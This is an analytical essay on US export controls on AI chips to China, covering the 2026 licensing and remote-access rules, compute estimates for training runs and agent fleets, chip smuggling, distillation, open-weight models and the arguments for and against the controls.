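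The United States tightened its limits on direct chip sales to China in April 2025 and later loosened them. The government first began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had built to comply with the 2023 limits, and in July it said it would grant them. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau would now judge each application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. A seller had to show that American customers would not wait longer for chips, have an American laboratory test each shipment, and send China no more than half as many chips of that model as it had shipped to customers in the United States. The stated purpose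 of the conditions was to stop China's computing power from exceeding America's.

Few of the approved Nvidia chips arrived in China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

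Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that chips meant for a company headquartered in China need a licence wherever they are shipped, but a Malaysian data centre could buy chips for itself and rent them out. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was mapping these legal rentals after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

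The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rented computing power. Its purpose is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and formally repeals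 most of the diffusion rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H200s in one data centre, or across several that work as one.

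### One training run or a million agents

To see what that limit would stop, suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of an H100 or H200. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip performs 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the developer needs about 320,000 chips. With 760 chips, it could perform only 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in the same time, about a quarter of the EU's training threshold.

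Running models takes chips too. Suppose a company runs a million agents continuously, each reading and writing 100 tokens a second. If the model uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, each agent needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. Suppose also that a chip manages 10¹⁴ operations a second when running a model, a quarter of its training speed because it spends more time waiting for data from memory. Each chip can then serve five agents, so the company needs 200,000 chips.

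| Task | Chips | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 90 days |
| The same run, spread over a year | 80,000 | 360 days |
| One million agents, 10 billion parameters per token | 20,000 | All year |
| One million agents, 100 billion parameters per token | 200,000 | All year |
| Ten million agents, 100 billion parameters per token | 2,000,000 | All year |

These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way, but the broad comparison still holds. The training run uses more chips than the agents at first, but then it ends. Over a year, the million agents that use 100 billion parameters per token take up about two and a half times as much chip time as the training run.

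A developer with too few chips can also train for longer. With half the chips, the same run takes twice as long. The developer cannot delay running an agent in the same way if someone needs it today.

### How many chips China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute built since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. An Epoch AI count of large chip clusters in May 2025 put the US share at about three quarters and China's at 15%. Because the methods differ, these figures are not evidence that China's share fell.

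Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by how many H100s would match them) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. A 10% share of that would be 1.7 million, roughly in line with the two million above.

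In *No Red Flags*, an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is roughly a million chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server. Part of their evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. China records goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Ordinary servers also take this route, but the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues think that only AI servers cost that much. Epoch AI found a similar mismatch in 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion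 of servers from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

### China's best models

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than compute alone would predict. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The central estimate for language models is that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the compute reaches the same ability about 23 months later. In 2026, the measured lag of Chinese open-weight models was only three to eight months, depending on the test, and it has shrunk while the controls have been in force.

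The controls may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips, and the controls leaked. The sevenfold ratio also compares countries, not laboratories. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, so the leading American developers may have had a smaller advantage over Moonshot or DeepSeek than the national totals suggest. That advantage could grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

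The rule on renting is a better test because it targets a way around the earlier rules. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

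Doubling the time between model releases less than doubles the average access lag. If each new model is three months behind the frontier when released, and releases come every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. With releases every twelve months, it grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. The average would rise by more than three months if the chip shortage also made each model weaker. Releases from other Chinese laboratories would shorten the lag, as would smaller updates like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published about three months after K3.

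Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete cut-off. The November rule allows licences and rentals below the limit, and Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The estimate comes from anonymous sources, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to make the damage sound large. It is still the most direct evidence that chips limit Chinese developers, and halving a developer's chips should double its training time.

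Three months would matter a good deal to people defending against hackers, who had just under five months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, but much less to a US lab that wanted to pause for a year.

### Distillation and efficiency

Distillation is one reason the lag is shorter than one would expect from the chip count. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already done the expensive work of finding out by trial and error which approaches solve hard problems.

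Suppose a Chinese developer collects a million answers from an American company's model, each 10,000 tokens long, for a total of 10¹⁰ tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they cost $250,000. If the developer's own model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and training takes six operations per parameter per token, one pass over the answers takes 6 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than a thousandth of one per cent of a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and a few dozen chips could do it in a week. The American company generates the answers on its own chips, so no export licence is involved.

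A developer that distills a stronger model still needs access to that model and a good model of its own to start from, which takes a large pretraining run. Its model also learns most about the kinds of questions the developer asked. The Business Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, and one of its sources says this is part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late. The AI companies' own account controls may have slowed Z.ai before the November rule did.

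Chinese developers also get more from each chip. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches models with two to three trillion. If the computing needed to run a model rises in proportion to its parameters, one chip can serve about three or four times as many users with GLM-5.4 as with those larger models. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, an American model with 32 billion parameters, does about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many, mainly because OLMo's training data was carefully selected.

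American laboratories benefit from efficiency gains too, so these gains do not close the gap by themselves. They help followers more when the leaders keep their methods secret and the followers publish theirs, because the followers then learn from one another. A shortage of chips also gives developers a strong reason to use them efficiently, so the controls may have caused some of China's progress in efficiency, though developers everywhere want cheaper models.

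### Who can run a mid-tier model

The controls have almost no effect on models that are already public. They can block chip shipments and access to data centres, but a public model's weights are a file that people in many countries have already copied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* did control weights, but only those of certain advanced closed-weight models, and that control ended with the rule's repeal.

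Running a published model takes few chips. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fill about 1,400 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so two ordinary servers with eight H200s each have room for the model and its working memory. Their combined score is about 2% of the limit in the November rule, so renting them to a Chinese company would not by itself require a data centre abroad to get a licence. The rule does not cover companies in Kenya or France.

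Cheaper chip rentals may help users elsewhere. The Business Times reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. AI shares were falling in the same weeks, so the rule may not have caused the price drop. The five countries that now need licences could lose some local capacity, but their residents can use models hosted elsewhere.

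If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing the weights of future models, the best open-weight model would be Amazon's Ergo. By Raschka's measure, such a halt would have added at most 84 days to the access lag on 3 December, and slower Chinese releases would have added less.

The chip shortage may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models, since a company without enough chips to serve its customers, like Moonshot after it unveiled Kimi K3, can let others run its model. The controls probably strengthen this incentive, though developers have other reasons to publish, such as winning customers away from American companies.

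### Depth of use inside China

The gap in compute is much larger. The United States has about seven times China's compute and a quarter of its population, or about thirty times as much compute per person. The difference in use is smaller, though still large, because American data centres serve customers all over the world and Chinese companies rent compute abroad.

A shortage this size does not keep people from using chatbots. Suppose each of China's 700 million users sends 20 questions a day, each question and answer takes 500 tokens, and the model is the one assumed for the million agents. If demand were even through the day, these users would need about 160,000 chips, fewer than the million agents would need. A country can therefore have more AI users than the United States with far fewer chips.

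The chip shortage would limit how many AI agents China could run. If China used all of its roughly two million H100-equivalents to run agents, it could support about ten million, or about one for every 70 Chinese workers. On the same assumptions, the United States could support about 60 million with its share of world compute, or more than one for every three American workers. Smaller models would raise both numbers, and better chips will raise them every year. But China would have to choose between training its next models and running its current ones long before the United States did.

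If Ding is right that broad, intensive use makes countries powerful, this is the most important effect of the controls, although officials mostly talk about leadership. The evidence for it is indirect. No survey compares how much work agents do in Chinese and American firms, and China has fewer chips partly because its companies have less money. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But a shortage of chips also reduces revenue, since a company cannot sell access to a model it lacks the chips to run, so it is hard to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of having less money.

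Part of China's chip shortage is Beijing's own choice. By the figures above, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could train a 10²⁷-operation model in about 48 days or run three million agents. Chinese internet companies wanted them, but several had obtained only about 10,000 each.

### Arguments over the controls

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue for controlling AI chips, which they compare to the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons because chips are physical, hard to make and essential to the most dangerous uses. They want governments to know where every high-end chip is, license its sale, check on it afterwards and have features built in that stop it from working outside approved locations. They also argue that when AI agents do much of a country's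 work, its economic power will depend on how many chips it has to run them as well as on how good its models are.

Their proposals mainly aim to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, a goal they think China shares. Keeping China behind is a different aim. A chip register could serve either purpose, but a ban on sales to China gives Beijing little reason to help with the register.

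The comparison between AI chips and uranium works well for training models but poorly for running them. Nearly all leading AI chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, so supply only needs to be controlled at a few points. However, each bomb needs its own uranium, while a model trained on 320,000 chips can run on 16. Chip controls can delay the first dangerous open-weight model, but once it is released they can do little to stop small numbers of people from using it.

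Many members of Congress think the controls are too weak. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a remote-access bill that has passed the House, and Senate proposals that would let Congress review chip licences, require the government to track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The administration has been less consistent. In November, President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a dispute with China.

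Opponents say the controls cost American companies customers and speed up their Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argued in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang has a financial interest, but some of the losses are measurable. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the analysts count $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Nanos and colleagues add that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of this business will come back if the data centres find other tenants.

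Chinese chipmakers can win most of their home market and still leave the country short of AI compute. In August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 had arrived too late, because Chinese chips were already taking over the market. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could drop to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

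Selling more American chips might not have prevented this competition either. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own industry. Huang's argument was stronger before 2022, when Chinese companies had little reason to doubt their supply of American chips.

The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI will matter most. If automated research or large numbers of agents decide the balance of power within two or three years, Huawei has little chance of catching up in time, and the controls are worth billions in lost sales. If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, China has time to build its own chip supply, and American companies will have given up a large market for a temporary advantage.
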